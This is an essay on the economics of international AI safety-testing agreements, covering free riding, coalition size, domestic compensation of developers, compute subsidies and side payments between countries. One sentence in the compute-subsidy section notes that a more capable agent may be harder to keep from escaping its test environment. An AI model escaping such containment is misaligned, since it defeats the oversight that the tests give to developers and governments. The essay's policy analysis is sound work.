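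*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agreements between states that could restart the race at any time. Such an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it only slightly improves its chance of winning. It is also more stable if it greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe, because a country that leaves then gives up more safety. A rule that holds back a finished model for a few weeks should give countries less to gain by breaking it than one that stops research for years, because breaking the shorter pause gains them only a few weeks.

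The same duty can also affect countries differently. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that the leading country may fear that joint safety work will improve its rival's models more than its own. Testing whether a model can help build nuclear or biological weapons also draws on secret information, which could leak to the other side. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verifying compliance may be among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate.

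Reciprocity also fails when the important rival is outside the agreement. If none of the developers that would take A's sales has to test, A still loses the full 70. If some of them do, A breaks even when outsiders take no more than 30 of the 70, ignoring any safety it gets from other members' tests. In this example, the agreement therefore has to cover the rivals that would win at least 57 percent of the lost sales, and the number of countries that sign matters much less. Open-weight models are especially hard to cover because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded, whatever the developer's home country later signs.

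Most countries have no frontier developer, so they have no tests of their own to offer in exchange. The FAO report compares this kind of problem to a polluted river. A country downstream can't deter the polluter by dumping waste into the same river, because the waste never flows back up. It can pay the country upstream to stop, or use another part of their relationship, such as trade, as leverage.

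Side payments create a new opportunity to free ride. In the example, B would pay A 40 for tests worth 70 to B. But if ten countries each gained 7 from the tests instead, none would pay 40 alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay. Barrett argues that such payments move the problem of cooperation from the countries that must act to the countries that must pay.

### Benefits for everyone and benefits for members

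A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It contrasts public goods with club goods, such as satellite networks and academic journals, which many people can use at once but which the owner can close to non-members.

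A testing agreement makes outsiders safer too if members' tests prevent an accident that would have spread across borders. But members can keep detailed test results, early warnings of software flaws and access to their markets for themselves.

As with benefit sharing, only the benefits that members keep for themselves give a country a reason to join. Suppose country C would pay 15 to meet the agreement's requirements, and its decision would not change what the members do. Fewer accidents, the agreement's main purpose, are worth 50 to C whether it joins or not, so they don't affect its decision. Test results that members keep confidential are worth another 20. C joins because it would have 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 as a member and 50 otherwise. If the members publish the test results, C would have 70 without joining and 55 if it joined, so it stays out.

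Publication is still often the better policy. If a hospital in C knows about a flaw, it can repair its systems before attackers take them over and use them against members. The Paris Call's public repository should therefore make countries safer, even though it gives none of them a reason to sign. Keeping results confidential makes more sense when they explain how to carry out an attack.

Other exclusive benefits don't require members to hide a danger. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for joint AI laboratories, where members would pool money and talent, and for a certification scheme under which members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. They also cite research suggesting that leading countries might favour sharing AI technology because it could increase their share of the world market. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus has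 made a similar suggestion for climate policy, in which participating countries would give one another trade benefits that non-participants could not get.

Describing AI safety as a global public good helps explain why markets and individual governments supply too little of it. A developer pays for its precautions but can't charge everyone who benefits from them. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that this description can make safety sound like everybody's job and so weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. The description can also worry developing countries, which may suspect that safety rules will slow their access to the technology.

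Sharing safety work can also spread capability. Better methods for understanding a model may help its developer make it more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They consider test protocols and incident procedures fairly easy to share without improving anyone's models, but not evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning. Rivals could agree to share the protocols with one another and leave the most advanced tests to national institutes.

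### Which kind of public good testing is

Public goods also differ in how contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983) compared three rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Suppose one country makes an effort of 3 and another an effort of 5. If the efforts add up, they have 8 units of the good. Under the weakest-link rule they have only 3, because the smallest effort sets the total, as with a sea wall that protects the land only up to the height of its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule they have 5, because only the greatest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine. Scott Barrett organised much of his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around the same distinctions, with separate chapters on mutual restraint and on common standards.

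Hirshleifer found that too little effort is a milder problem under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and a worse one under the best-shot rule. A country that does less than the others under the weakest-link rule lowers the benefit for everyone, including itself, whereas under the best-shot rule it can wait for another country to succeed and lose nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions.

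A new safety test is close to a best-shot good, one whose benefit to everyone depends on the best single effort. Once one institute can reliably measure whether a model can attack a power grid, others can copy its method, so other governments have a reason to leave the work to Britain's well-funded AISI. The joint tests in several languages showed that copying is imperfect, and a second team may have to adapt the method to local conditions.

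Searching a model for faults is more like a total-effort good, because each additional run can reveal something the earlier ones missed, although the chance of finding anything new falls as the search goes on. Ten institutes that divide the work will usually find more faults than one working alone, but each can hope that the others will do it.

A duty to withhold dangerous models comes closest to the weakest-link case. If four developers withhold models that can help make a biological weapon and a fifth releases one just as capable, the four have protected very few people. A country can undermine the others' restraint in this way only if it has a developer able to build such a model.

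Suppose that, in the two-country example, safety improves only if both countries test, because attackers will otherwise use whichever model nobody checked. If both test, each still gets the full 130 in safety and pays 30, for a gain of 100. If A skips its tests while B continues, A gets 70 in extra sales and no safety. Since 100 is more than 70, A prefers to test as long as it expects B to do so. If it expects B not to, testing would cost it 100 and achieve nothing.

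This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries testing is now a stable outcome, although neither testing is stable too. Each country needs confidence that the other will test, and an agreement with good inspections could provide it without payments. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in climate policy, where countries would be less tempted to defect if each preferred to do its part once most others had committed.

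Real testing probably falls between the two versions. A's tests protect people from A's own model even when B tests nothing, and an attacker who has to use a weaker model may do less damage. With these numbers, if B tests, A is better off testing too once somewhat more than half of the safety benefit depends on both of them testing. Hirshleifer's result is also less reassuring for AI because it describes a country that saves effort by doing less, whereas a country that skips AI tests may save effort and also win customers.

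### Why agreements with many members tend to achieve little

Consider ten identical countries. Each can run safety tests that cost it 100 and bring a benefit of 40 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone would not test, because it would pay 100 and receive 40. Now suppose that countries that join an agreement do whatever is best for the members as a group. If two countries joined, they still would not test, because each would pay 100 and receive 80. If three joined, they would test, because each would pay 100 and receive 120, a gain of 20.

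The agreement then stays at three members. If one left, the other two would stop testing, and the country that left would lose its gain of 20. No outsider wants to join, because it already receives 120 for nothing and would net only 60 as the fourth member.

If each country's tests bring a benefit of only 11 to every country, nine members would receive 99 each and would not test. Ten would receive 110 each and would test, so all ten countries join, and none leaves, because a single departure would end the testing. But each country gains very little from the agreement.

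| Benefit to each country from one country's tests | Members of the stable agreement | World's gain from the agreement | World's gain if all ten tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with models in which countries choose how much to do. His later FAO report gives a simple version. With Q for the total effort of all countries and q for a country's own effort, each country's net benefit is

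wQ − cq²/2

where w is the benefit of one more unit of effort and c determines how fast costs rise. A country acting alone chooses w/c. If k countries form an agreement, each also counts the benefit to the other members and chooses kw/c.

To find how many will stay, set w and c to 1. A member that leaves reduces its own effort from k to 1. The k − 1 countries that remain each reduce theirs by 1, because they have one member fewer to care about. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1), which is what the leaver loses, and it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Its gain from staying is therefore

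2(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)(3 − k)/2

The result is positive with two members, zero with three, and negative with four or more. If an indifferent country joins, the agreement has three members, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred. In Barrett's example with ten countries, a three-member agreement raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The agreement achieves about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

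Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of countries that join ranges from none to all. But Barrett found that when many countries share a problem, most sign only if full cooperation would improve very little on what they do separately. When one country among many leaves, the others hardly change what they want to do, so their threat to cut back is too weak to keep it in the agreement. Barrett added in a 1999 article that cooperation is often hardest when its gains are largest, because preventing free riding then requires penalties so severe that nobody believes the members will impose them.

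A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that an agreement has changed anything. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and Barrett asked whether they had agreed to cooperate or only written down what they would have done anyway. Even when every country joins a treaty, countries can free ride by keeping its duties light. The Bletchley and Paris summit declarations fit this pattern, but they don't prove the theory, because diplomats often start with broad statements and negotiate duties later.

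### How well the coalition model fits AI

Some of the model's assumptions hold for AI testing. No outside authority can make the United States or China test, either can leave an agreement, and countries that don't join still benefit from the members' precautions. The EU's AI Act is an exception to the first assumption.

Only a handful of countries host the developers that matter, so the assumption of many identical countries does not hold. In Barrett's simplest model, if there were only two countries, both would sign. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, builds on earlier work that found that differences between countries' costs and benefits can make larger and more useful agreements stable. These differences also make it easier to see who will join first, since some countries gain more than others.

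A large state may even gain enough to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues discuss such "privileged" providers, and Bucknall and colleagues describe a near example. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The United States might share some AI tests with China for the same reason, but it would give up much more by delaying its own best models.

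The punishment in the model does not fit AI testing very well. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that when a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by doing less, and so punish themselves as well. It is hard to imagine the British institute stopping its checks on whether models can help with biological weapons because Canada had left an agreement. The punishment fits delays to release better, because if China stopped holding back its models, American companies would press their government to let them stop too, and the government might well agree.

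Barrett also argues that a treaty strong enough to keep members from leaving is also strong enough to deter cheating, because a cheat has no reason to do anything worse than act like a non-member. This works only if the other members notice the cheating. Unlike withdrawal, which has to be public, cheating could go unnoticed if a country's developers ran weak tests, or none, in private.

Rivalry makes staying outside the agreement more tempting than the model suggests. In the ten-country example, outsiders benefit from the members' tests and do nothing to harm the members. But an AI developer that doesn't test its systems also takes customers from members' companies, and its government may gain a military advantage. Barrett calls the movement of business to non-members trade leakage. Leakage makes free riding worse, but it also gives members a reason to carry out a threat to restrict trade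 with outsiders, because the restrictions protect their own companies.

The models also assume that everyone knows the costs and benefits. In RAND's version, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and in Barrett's, all countries know w and c. In practice, governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and how much harm tests would prevent. In the two-country example, A gained 30 when the rival had to test, before counting the safety it got from the rival's tests. If A's officials think the danger is half as great, they would value the benefit at home at 30 instead of 60, and that gain would disappear. B's officials may agree about the danger but play it down, hoping A will offer them something to join.

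New evidence can change these estimates quickly, as Mythos did in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. Joint tests could change them more gradually, because officials who have watched the same model carry out the same attack would find it harder to disagree about the danger.

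## Paying developers at home

A government that subsidises its own developers only moves money within the country, so the subsidy cannot by itself turn a national loss into a gain. In the two-country example, country A loses 40 by testing alone, and it still loses 40 if its government refunds the 100 that the developer spent.

Funding the refund through taxes may increase the loss, because taxes discourage some work and investment, so a country gives up more than 100 to raise 100. Economists call the difference the excess burden, and the full cost of each unit of revenue the marginal cost of public funds. In its 1992 guidelines for analysing federal programmes, the US Office of Management and Budget used an excess burden of 25 cents per dollar. At that rate, the refund costs taxpayers 125, and A loses 65.

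Public spending improves the national result only if it reduces a real cost instead of moving it to someone else. Of A's cost of 100, 70 is sales lost while the developer waits for results. If the government hired enough testers to halve the wait, and lost sales fell in proportion, A would save 35. With an excess burden of 25 percent, the extra testers would be worth hiring at any price up to 28.

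### Who can block an agreement

A government may still need to pay its developers if they can stop an agreement that would benefit the country. Suppose A's tests are worth 110 at home instead of 60. A as a whole gains 10 by testing, but the 110 goes to millions of people who use banks and hospitals, while the developer bears the whole cost of 100. To win the developer over, the government pays it 100. If m is the excess burden on each unit of tax revenue, A ends up with

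110 − 100 − 100m

This is positive only if m is below 0.10. At the American guideline of 0.25, full compensation would turn A's gain from the agreement into a loss of 15.

The government can try to pay less. With m at 0.25, it can afford at most 40, because the excess burden of 10 on that payment uses up the whole national gain. That would cover the tests, which cost 30, and only a seventh of the lost sales. If the agreement also binds the rival, however, the developer loses no sales and needs only 30. A could then afford to compensate the developer even with the original benefit of 60, because 60 − 30 − 30m stays positive until m reaches 1.

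A company can block a treaty even though it has no vote on it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators try to agree on a text. At Level II, each needs approval at home. Putnam called this approval ratification, and he used the term for any decision, however informal, that is needed to endorse the deal or carry it out. For example, ratification fails if a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate.

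American developers could do the same to a testing agreement. They voluntarily let CAISI and AISI examine unreleased models, so without a new law the US government could not promise other countries more access than the companies are willing to give. A formal treaty would also need the approval of the Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block it.

Putnam used "win-set" to mean all the agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. When an agreement's costs fall on a few people, those people tend to have extra influence over ratification. In the example, the developer has 100 at stake, while each citizen has a tiny share of 110. Compensation widens the win-set by giving the strongest opponent a reason to stop objecting.

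A narrow win-set also makes a country's promises less believable. Putnam used the term voluntary defection for a government breaking an agreement because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government defects involuntarily when it wants to keep its word but can't get the measure approved. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. China or the EU might hesitate to slow its own developers in return for an American promise that Congress could also fail to ratify.

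Governments can also win approval at home without spending anything. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States to stop controlling domestic oil prices. Each policy already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but they were losing the argument until foreign pressure strengthened them. German officials had privately wanted more stimulus, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into it. A Chinese offer to test could similarly strengthen American officials who want mandatory tests.

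An international deal can also give a domestic group something its own government can't provide alone. Putnam called this synergistic linkage. Reciprocal testing would be an example, because Washington can't order a Chinese developer to wait for test results, but it can offer American companies an agreement under which Beijing gives that order.

Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, examined compensation between groups inside a country, which he called internal side-payments. In one of his cases, from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, the European Community wanted to make a concession to the United States on prunes that would have hurt French growers. An official visited the growers and worked out changes to a Community scheme so that it would pay them as much as they stood to lose.

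Mayer also found that a country can sometimes gain by leaving its domestic opponents unsatisfied. A negotiator who can truthfully say that companies at home would reject a deal is better placed to hold out for more. If Washington compensated its developers in full, it would lose that argument, and other governments would have less reason to offer payments. Mayer pointed out that an agreement can satisfy every group with the power to block it and still be bad for the nation. In the example, a government that paid its developer 100, with an excess burden of 25 percent, would get that result.

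### Forms of support

The main forms of support differ in which part of the developer's cost they can cover.

| Form | Costs it can offset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for testing | Staff and computing for tests | May pay for tests the developer would have run anyway |
| Free government testing | Staff and computing, and some of the delay if the institute works fast | The institute may depend on the developer's goodwill |
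| Tax relief | Testing expenses of developers that owe tax | Developers can relabel ordinary research as testing |
| Procurement | Lost sales, if the government promises to buy tested models | Favours companies that already sell to the government |
| Cheap computing | Any cost | Developers can use it to build more capable models |
| Support that depends on certification | Any cost | Works only if the certifier can tell safe models from unsafe ones |

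Most of the public money known to support frontier testing pays for government institutes such as CAISI and AISI, which gives developers a subsidy in kind. Governments spend far more on building capability. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that in China, Shenzhen's city government offers 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in computing subsidies and covers up to half of a company's computing costs. Shenzhen's subsidies alone are more than four times CAISI's $15 million. Beijing's city government offers another 100 million yuan. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, 40 times the C$50 million it set aside for a safety institute. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories.

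These programmes have purposes other than compensating developers for safety duties, and some of the computing goes to universities and small firms. But they show that governments could afford to pay for testing. How a subsidy is labelled also matters, because a government could describe much of its existing industrial support as compensation for a treaty.

Even a grant reserved for testing can end up paying for capability. Suppose A's developer would have spent 20 of the 30 on tests without any agreement. The agreement then adds only 10 to its costs. If the government pays for all 30, the developer has 20 left over for training its next model. A government could avoid much of this windfall by paying only for tests that the agreement adds, but it would need to know how much testing the developer had already planned, and the developer has an incentive to understate that amount.

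The largest developers hardly need grants for testing, because the tests cost little compared with their other spending. Their main loss would be time, which a grant for testing doesn't give back. Smaller developers may need more help if an agreement sets a threshold low enough to include them.

Tax relief has a similar problem, and it is worth least to a company that makes losses, unless the government pays out the unused credit in cash. Procurement comes closest to replacing lost sales, and it gives the government something for its money. But a government that promises to buy a model before the test results are in has an interest in the model doing well.

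Free testing can also compromise the tester. An institute that relies on voluntary access may soften its reports to keep that access. Koivula and Tlaie point to other conflicts of interest. Assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work there later. As a warning, Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They recommend assigning assessors to a different company after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference.

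Inspection can start with private money. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the inspection system now known as TÜV. Boiler owners had a strong reason to pay, since a faulty boiler was likely to kill their own workers and wreck their premises. But the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall mostly on people other than its developer.

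Support for developers can also prompt other countries to match it. If A pays its developer to make up for lost sales and B does the same, taxpayers in both countries are poorer and neither developer gains an advantage. World Trade Organization rules offer some protection against this by prohibiting subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods, and by allowing members to respond to other targeted subsidies that harm their industries. But these rules cover goods, and developers sell access to their models mainly as a service. The organisation has no comparable general rules for subsidies to services.

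An expired part of the same rules could serve as a model for a testing agreement. Until the end of 1999, WTO members could help existing plants adapt to new environmental laws without risking a challenge, if the help was a single payment covering no more than 20 percent of the cost. A testing agreement could similarly allow support for the added cost of mandatory tests and require members to report that support to one another. Because developers keep releasing new models, the agreement would have to allow repeated payments, which would make the limit harder to enforce.

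### Why cheaper computing can reduce safety

Governments already know how to support developers with cheap computing, and developers want it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this support affects safety when developers compete.

Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit. It uses x units to make its model safer and y units to make it perform better. Its performance p and safety s are

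p = B·y^β

s = A·x^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s), or 90 percent when s = 9.

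A developer's probability of winning the race, q, is its share of all the developers' performance added together. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a loss of d. If σ is the probability that no developer causes a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Performance raises q but makes safety more expensive. The developer also bears only its own loss d and ignores the losses a disaster would cause everyone else.

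Now suppose that computing becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both x and y. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, which reduces safety by a factor of 2^(θβ). The extra safety work raises it by a factor of 2^α. Altogether, safety changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

This is less than 1, meaning that the model becomes less safe, if θ is greater than α/β.

For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling the computing lowers s by 16 percent. A developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster would then have a chance of about 88 percent. With two such developers, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 81 to 78 percent. If θ is only 0.5, the same doubling raises that chance from 81 to about 84 percent.

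A real developer would also reconsider how to divide its computing between safety and performance. To allow for this, Jensen and colleagues searched by computer for equilibria, where no developer can do better by changing its plan alone. For identical developers, cheaper computing still made disaster more likely when θ exceeded α/β and less likely when θ was below it.

They did not estimate θ for real systems, and it probably varies with the type of danger. As models improve, it may get easier to train a chatbot to avoid abusive language but harder to keep a more capable agent from escaping its test environment. A government that gives out computing power in return for signing an agreement would be relying on θ being low.

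In the model, a government can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as it likes by giving only one developer cheap enough computing. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, so the favoured developer can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can raise the probability of disaster, because it makes that developer more capable without ending the race. The near-zero risk also depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a developer that wanted the most powerful possible system for its own sake would not slow down after beating its rivals.

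This strategy is unlikely to work between countries. If the United States heavily subsidised one American developer and China subsidised one Chinese developer, neither would have a decisive lead, and the result would look more like the case in which computing gets cheaper for everyone. The model also leaves out the great power that a single dominant developer would have over its customers and its government.

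When a government can afford only a moderate discount, it is hard to choose whom to help. Jensen and colleagues simulated two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halved the price of computing for one of them. When any developer could cause a disaster and θ was low, helping the less productive developer was safer because it kept that developer from falling behind and neglecting safety. When θ was high enough, helping the leader was better because it relieved the pressure on the developer most likely to win. When θ was very high, helping neither was safest.

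Supporting the more cautious developer can also backfire. In many of the simulations, helping the developer that expected to lose more in a disaster made a disaster more likely than helping its rival did. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post on the same model, gives a plausible explanation. When the cautious developer gets cheaper computing, its rival takes more risks to keep pace. If the less cautious developer gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure to take those risks, and the cautious developer remains fairly careful without help.

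If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, however, and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, helping its more worried rival is safer once their beliefs differ enough. A government would therefore need to know how much the developers' beliefs differ and whether the loser can still do great harm. Developers that have fallen behind can still release dangerous models, so the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster looks doubtful for biological or cyber risks.

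These results are weaker than mathematical proofs. Jensen and colleagues checked each claim at a selection of parameter values and accepted it if it held at all of them. The developers in their model also make one choice each and cannot leave the race. But the model shows that a government cannot assume cheap computing will improve safety merely because it goes to a company that has promised to be careful.

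### Rewarding safety directly

Governments can avoid part of this problem by attaching conditions to the money. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies in a similar model. The first makes computing cheaper only when developers use it for safety research. The second subsidises all of a developer's spending, but only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a required level of safety. The third penalises developers that fall short of that level. All three generally improve safety more than providing computing that developers can use as they wish, and the certified subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than discounted computing for safety research.

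The auditor has to judge how safe the developer will be after it receives the money. A developer with a good record could otherwise take the subsidy and use it to speed up. Developers that didn't qualify might also become more reckless trying to keep up with a better-funded competitor. With a certified subsidy, any developer can qualify, including one that was careless before.

A shared safety test could supply the certificate, but it would have to be better than today's tests. A developer that earns 50 by passing has more incentive to train its model for the test or hide bad results. It might be safer to pay developers for completing the tests and reporting all the results, good or bad. This would reward honesty but give developers no extra reason to fix the problems the tests found, so that incentive would have to come from the obligation to withhold a failed model.

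Penalties cost taxpayers much less than subsidies, and developers might welcome them. If their race is a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable for everyone lets each developer expect the others to be careful too. This helps explain why a company might resist a testing rule that applies only to itself but support the same rule for the whole industry. A domestic penalty doesn't apply to foreign rivals, however, so it gives developers no such assurance about them.

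*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a race where ignoring safety makes a developer faster. In the model, developers reward and punish one another, although Jensen and colleagues describe the work as a study of government taxes and subsidies. A careful developer can slow a careless one, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate with it, or can help another careful developer go faster. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

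Which incentive works better depends on how risky carelessness is. If a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, the model has three zones:

- Above a 78 percent risk that carelessness ends in disaster, developers choose safety without any incentives.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness wins.
- Below 33 percent, speed is worth the risk for everyone.

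In the middle zone, punishment usually reduced carelessness at least as well as reward. Rewards did better only when they were costly to give and had an even larger effect on the developer receiving them. In the low-risk zone, strong punishments could hold back useful innovation, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are safer when the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties are stronger when it is clearly high.

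In the model, a disaster is a loss only to the developer that caused it, so the model understates the case for penalties when the harm spreads to other people and countries. Its use of speed as the reward is more helpful. A government could move developers that cooperate fully up the testing queue, which would cost far less than compensating them for a long delay. But it would have to add testers, or other developers would wait longer.

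For less severe harms, a developer's customers may already provide some of the incentive for safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The businesses lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. But they bargain over the price, so the developer receives only part of the value of its safety work and may do less of it than would be best for the industry as a whole.

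A subsidy for the developer's safety work can close this gap and raise both safety and profits. Audits and fines raise safety without a subsidy, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. This resembles Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for an assessment fund, except that businesses using AI would contribute as well as developers. But Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. A bank can demand a lower price for a chatbot that misleads its customers, but people harmed by someone else's use of an AI model have no contract with the developer.

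Developers would still race each other even if safety work were generously funded. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers competing to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumed that at full speed, with 5 percent of computing going to safety, the chance of catastrophe along the way was 75 percent. If all three had to devote 25 percent of their computing to safety while the race continued, the chance fell to 53.6 percent. If they all accepted the same limit on research that makes models more capable, it fell to 4.1 percent.

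The 75 percent figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than a measurement, and Gan calls his own numbers illustrative. The comparison matters more than the exact figures. A developer that spends more on safety still gains just as much from arriving first. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Subsidizing the audits would not change that, but a testing agreement that makes every developer wait for test results would slow the race at least a little.

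### Evidence that compensation wins support

Research on trade and climate policy gives some idea of whether compensation at home makes international commitments easier to accept. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) used records from individual plants to compare American job losses from foreign competition over eight years with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters reacted more strongly to these losses than to other job losses. Between 2000 and 2004, however, the president lost fewer votes over them in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for special training and income support.

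This evidence comes from real elections but not from an experiment, so places where more workers got help may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions. It also concerns voters who punish a president after losing their jobs, whereas AI developers would try to stop an agreement before it took effect.

Climate policy offers a closer parallel, because governments that limit emissions have often compensated polluting firms directly, by giving them some permits instead of selling them. *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods* (Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky, 2010) simulated an American scheme of this kind. Giving away fewer than 15 percent of the permits was generally enough to protect the profits of the eleven industries that would otherwise have lost the most. Giving away all of them would have overcompensated these industries, in many cases more than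 doubling their profits.

Companies needed so little compensation because they could pass most of the cost on to their customers. AI developers could do the same if all their important competitors had to run the same tests. A developer whose rivals didn't have to run them would lose more sales if it raised its prices, so it would need much more compensation. Companies may also ask for far more than they need, and a government that accepts their figures without checking them could greatly overpay them.

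Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022), in *Creating Climate Coalitions*, surveyed people in the United States and India, including residents of coal-producing regions, about compensation for people whom climate policy or climate change would hurt. All the groups surveyed showed considerable support for helping those people. Residents of the coal regions preferred compensation for lost jobs. The general public preferred investments and payments that reached more people, and put less weight on compensating particular groups.

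These answers concern coal workers, who attract more sympathy than some of the world's most valuable companies. A payment to OpenAI or Google for accepting safety tests could lose a government more voters than it wins, even if it removes the companies' objections. Adding testing staff and holding foreign rivals to the same obligation would be easier to defend in public, and would reduce the delay and lost sales that developers care about most.

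## Paying other countries to join

A payment from abroad can turn A's loss into a gain, which a domestic subsidy cannot do. In the base example, A loses 40 by testing alone, and country B, which here hosts no developer, gains 70 from A's tests. Any payment from B to A between 40 and 70 leaves both better off. If they split the surplus of 30 (70 − 40) equally, B pays 55 and each country ends up with 15.

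### What moves the price

The price depends on what each country would have without a deal. Suppose B could avoid 30 of the harm by spending 10 on repairing its own software. It would then gain 20 without A's help, so A's tests would be worth only 50 more to it. The price would have to fall between 40 and 50, and an equal split would set it at 45. A's alternatives also affect the price. If a customer offered A's developer 10 extra to deliver an untested model immediately, testing would cost A 50 instead of 40. With B's original benefit of 70, an equal split would then set the price at 60.

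The size of the payment also depends on how patient each side is. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two sides that take turns making offers while delay makes the deal worth less to both. If the offers come in quick succession, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. If B discounts future benefits at twice A's yearly rate, A gets two thirds of the 30 and the payment rises to 60. B is probably less patient, because its banks and hospitals are exposed every month that A's models go untested, while A's developer keeps selling them.

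Greater danger usually makes a deal easier. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, cite a general result that, in problems like the prisoner's dilemma, the bargaining range widens as the shared risk grows. If A's tests prevented a tenth more harm in each country, A would need a payment of at least 34 and B would pay up to 77, so the surplus would grow from 30 to 43. But once the tests are worth 100 to A, A will run them without payment. A government that hopes to be paid therefore has a reason to understate the danger to its own people.

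*International Environment Conventions*, an early model of pollution treaties, starts from the fact that the best plan for all countries together can leave some of them worse off than no agreement would. Those countries will refuse the plan unless they are paid to join. Governments that rule out payments therefore have to settle for a plan that achieves less overall but harms no country, in which the countries most worried about pollution make the largest cuts. This works poorly for AI because many of the countries most worried about untested models have no developer, so they cannot make up for another country's missing tests by running more of their own.

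### Five countries and one bill

If five countries that gain 14 each replace B, they still gain 70 together, and A still needs 40. Two of them could pay at most 28, so at least three must contribute.

| Countries that pay | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.33 | 0.67 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | – |

If exactly three pay, none of them will drop out, because the remaining two payers could not raise 40 and A would stop testing. But each of the five would much rather be one of the two that pay nothing. And if the three countries' officials lowered their estimate of the benefit even slightly, from 14 to 13, the three could no longer cover A's loss.

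The payment has solved A's problem but created the same problem among the payers, as Barrett warned. This problem among payers also occurs in practice. Finus (2004) notes in *Modesty pays* that only some modern environmental treaties provide for transfers, and that members of those treaties have built up a large backlog of unpaid contributions.

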